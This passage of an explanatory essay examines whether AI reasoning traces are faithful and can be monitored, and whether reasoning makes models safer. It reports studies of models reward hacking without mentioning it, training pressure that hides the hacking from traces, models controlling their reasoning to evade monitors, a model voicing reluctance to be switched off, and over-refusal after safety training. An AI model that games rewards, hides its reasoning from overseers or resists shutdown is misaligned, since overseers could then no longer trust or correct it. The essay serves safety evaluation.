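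In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of the problems, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These questions were easy enough for a model to use a hint without writing about it. A model that needs written steps to carry out a complicated plan is less able to leave them out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks that required such steps.

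Training can make reasoning traces less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for reward hacking, which means earning the reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

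Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 weren't. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which about 80 would be mentioned and 46 wouldn't. An evaluator who only counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

This was a single small training run, not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

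A trace can also become less useful because the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. According to draganover, the model is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs text through some of its layers repeatedly and so can do more calculation before each token.

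Evidence on how well models can control their reasoning has also become less reassuring. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this lack of control as a safeguard, because a model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning will struggle to hide a plan there. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. OpenAI expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable. Cheng adds that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this when the model was released because no test for it existed yet.

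### Does reasoning make a model safer?

The strongest case that it does comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series models to reason about safety rules:

1. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It put the relevant rules into the prompt, collected answers whose reasoning referred to them, and then removed the rules from the prompts.
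3. It trained the model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall and apply the rules by itself.
4. It used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that could see the rules.

The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, even disguised ones, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In OpenAI's example, a user encoded a request, and the model decoded it, detected the trick and refused. A model that had to answer immediately might well have missed it.

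However, o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its reasoning. The improvement may have come partly from training on the text of the rules, and the comparison can't separate this from the benefit of thinking for longer.

Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a more direct test. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, did this with four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They counted how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, and how often it solved mathematics problems:

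| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on | Mathematics correct, reasoning off | Mathematics correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Reasoning made all four models more harmful, including the last one, which hardly improved at mathematics. Yan and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning often focused on how to carry out a request and left out whether they should.

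The researchers also found that the kind of reasoning mattered more than its length. Some traces contained habits such as seeking easy confirmation of a first answer or relying on familiar options. When the researchers steered eight models towards such habits, harmful answers became about 10% more common on average. They then trained the models on mathematics solutions rewritten to contain these habits, and all eight became more harmful. Training on solutions of similar length without the habits made five of the eight less harmful. A long trace can therefore contain the lazy sort of thinking that Kahneman associated with System 1.

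More recent results are also mixed. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) finds that, with reasoning on, models tend to be less safe against plain harmful requests but safer against attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful reply as if the model had written it. On one set of such attacks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never complied with reasoning on, but did so 35.2% of the time with it off. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) finds that reasoning makes models more honest, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The models generally settled on an answer long before they finished reasoning.

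Gema and colleagues asked models whether they minded being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and barely changed for DeepSeek R1. Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real, and what a model writes about being switched off is weak evidence of what it would do. The result still shows that a judgement made at one reasoning length may not apply at another.

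Ri and colleagues found that reasoning mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. With reasoning on, three of their four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS to reason about its rules, which may explain the difference.

Special safety training can have the same drawback. *ThinkSafe* (2026) presents a method for training a model on safe reasoning that the model itself has written. The method cut Qwen3-14B's average harmfulness score from 17.4 to 3.0 with almost no loss of reasoning ability. Ri and colleagues tried it on the smaller Qwen3-8B with harder requests. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. The two results are compatible because the tests were different, but the rise in refusals would matter a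 great deal to users.

Whether reasoning makes a model safer depends on the model, its training and the type of request. An evaluator has to test a model with reasoning on to know how safe it is in that mode, and has to test it with reasoning off as well if customers can turn it off.

### Why a careful trace is tempting evidence

Suppose an evaluator reads a trace in which a model lists the risks of an action, considers who might suffer, and then goes ahead. The evaluator concludes that the model thought carefully, so the action is probably safe. This is attribute substitution, because the evaluator has replaced the hard question of whether the model behaves safely with the much easier question of whether the text looks careful, which anyone can answer by reading it.

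The substitution is especially tempting because careful reasoning is decent evidence about people. Someone who lists the risks of a plan has usually thought about them, but a model may list them because its training rewarded reasoning traces that list risks. In the traces Ri and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of the apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

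Careful-looking reasoning may be only weak evidence that a model's action is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that a model takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and writes careful-looking reasoning before 95% of the safe actions and 80% of the harmful ones. About 940 safe actions and 8 harmful ones then follow such reasoning, so the chance that one of these actions is harmful is about 0.8%, compared with 1% for all actions.

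The comparison with System 1 can also serve as an excuse. If a model does something dangerous in its fast mode, a colleague might call it a reflex and say the model would have acted safely if it had reasoned first. This might be true, but the Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers when they reasoned. The colleague could check by running the same request again with reasoning on.

An evaluator can also test whether the passage of reasoning that reassured them affected what the model did. They can cut the trace just before that passage, generate the rest many times, and count how often the model acts differently. If it almost always acts the same way, the decision was probably settled before the passage.

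### How much of the comparison survives

People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

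Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by guessing at a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) replied that people report their thoughts more accurately if they speak while still working on a problem. A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it before the final answer.

An unfaithful trace therefore doesn't prove that a model reasons in a completely different way from people. Nisbett and Wilson's result is a reason to trust people's explanations less, not to trust traces more. Traces do have one practical advantage, because an evaluator can delete a sentence and run the same model again from the same point, whereas a shopper who has chosen stockings can't go back and repeat that first choice.

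A second reply is that the human systems may be less separate than Kahneman's account suggests. If Forst and Glöckner are right that a single process can produce both intuitive and deliberate decisions, a single network with a fast and a slow mode is more like a human mind than it first seems. But that similarity would not support calling the modes System 1 and System 2. The single-process view would also remove the main reason for trusting the slow mode, which was that a separate system had checked the answer.

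Incomplete reasoning traces can still help people catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and other organisations, recommended using traces alongside other safety methods but warned that they might not stay informative. A trace that contains a plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, and one with no sign of misbehaviour is some, though weaker, evidence of safety.

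Suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are hacks, and that a reader catches every hack the model mentions in its trace and never raises a false alarm. At the rate of unmentioned hacks Google reported for the start of its training run, a solution whose trace mentions no hack would have about a 1.2% chance of being one. At the rate for the end of the run, the chance would be about 3.9%. Both are well below 10%, so the traces would be worth reading in either case, but an evaluator who relied on the old rate would underestimate the chance of a hack by a factor of about three.

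Further training may improve the rate. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its answer. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways, and monitoring improved in all three. But a trace can help a reader predict the answer without giving the real reason for it, so evaluators would still need hints, cuts and other experiments to test whether the reasoning is faithful.
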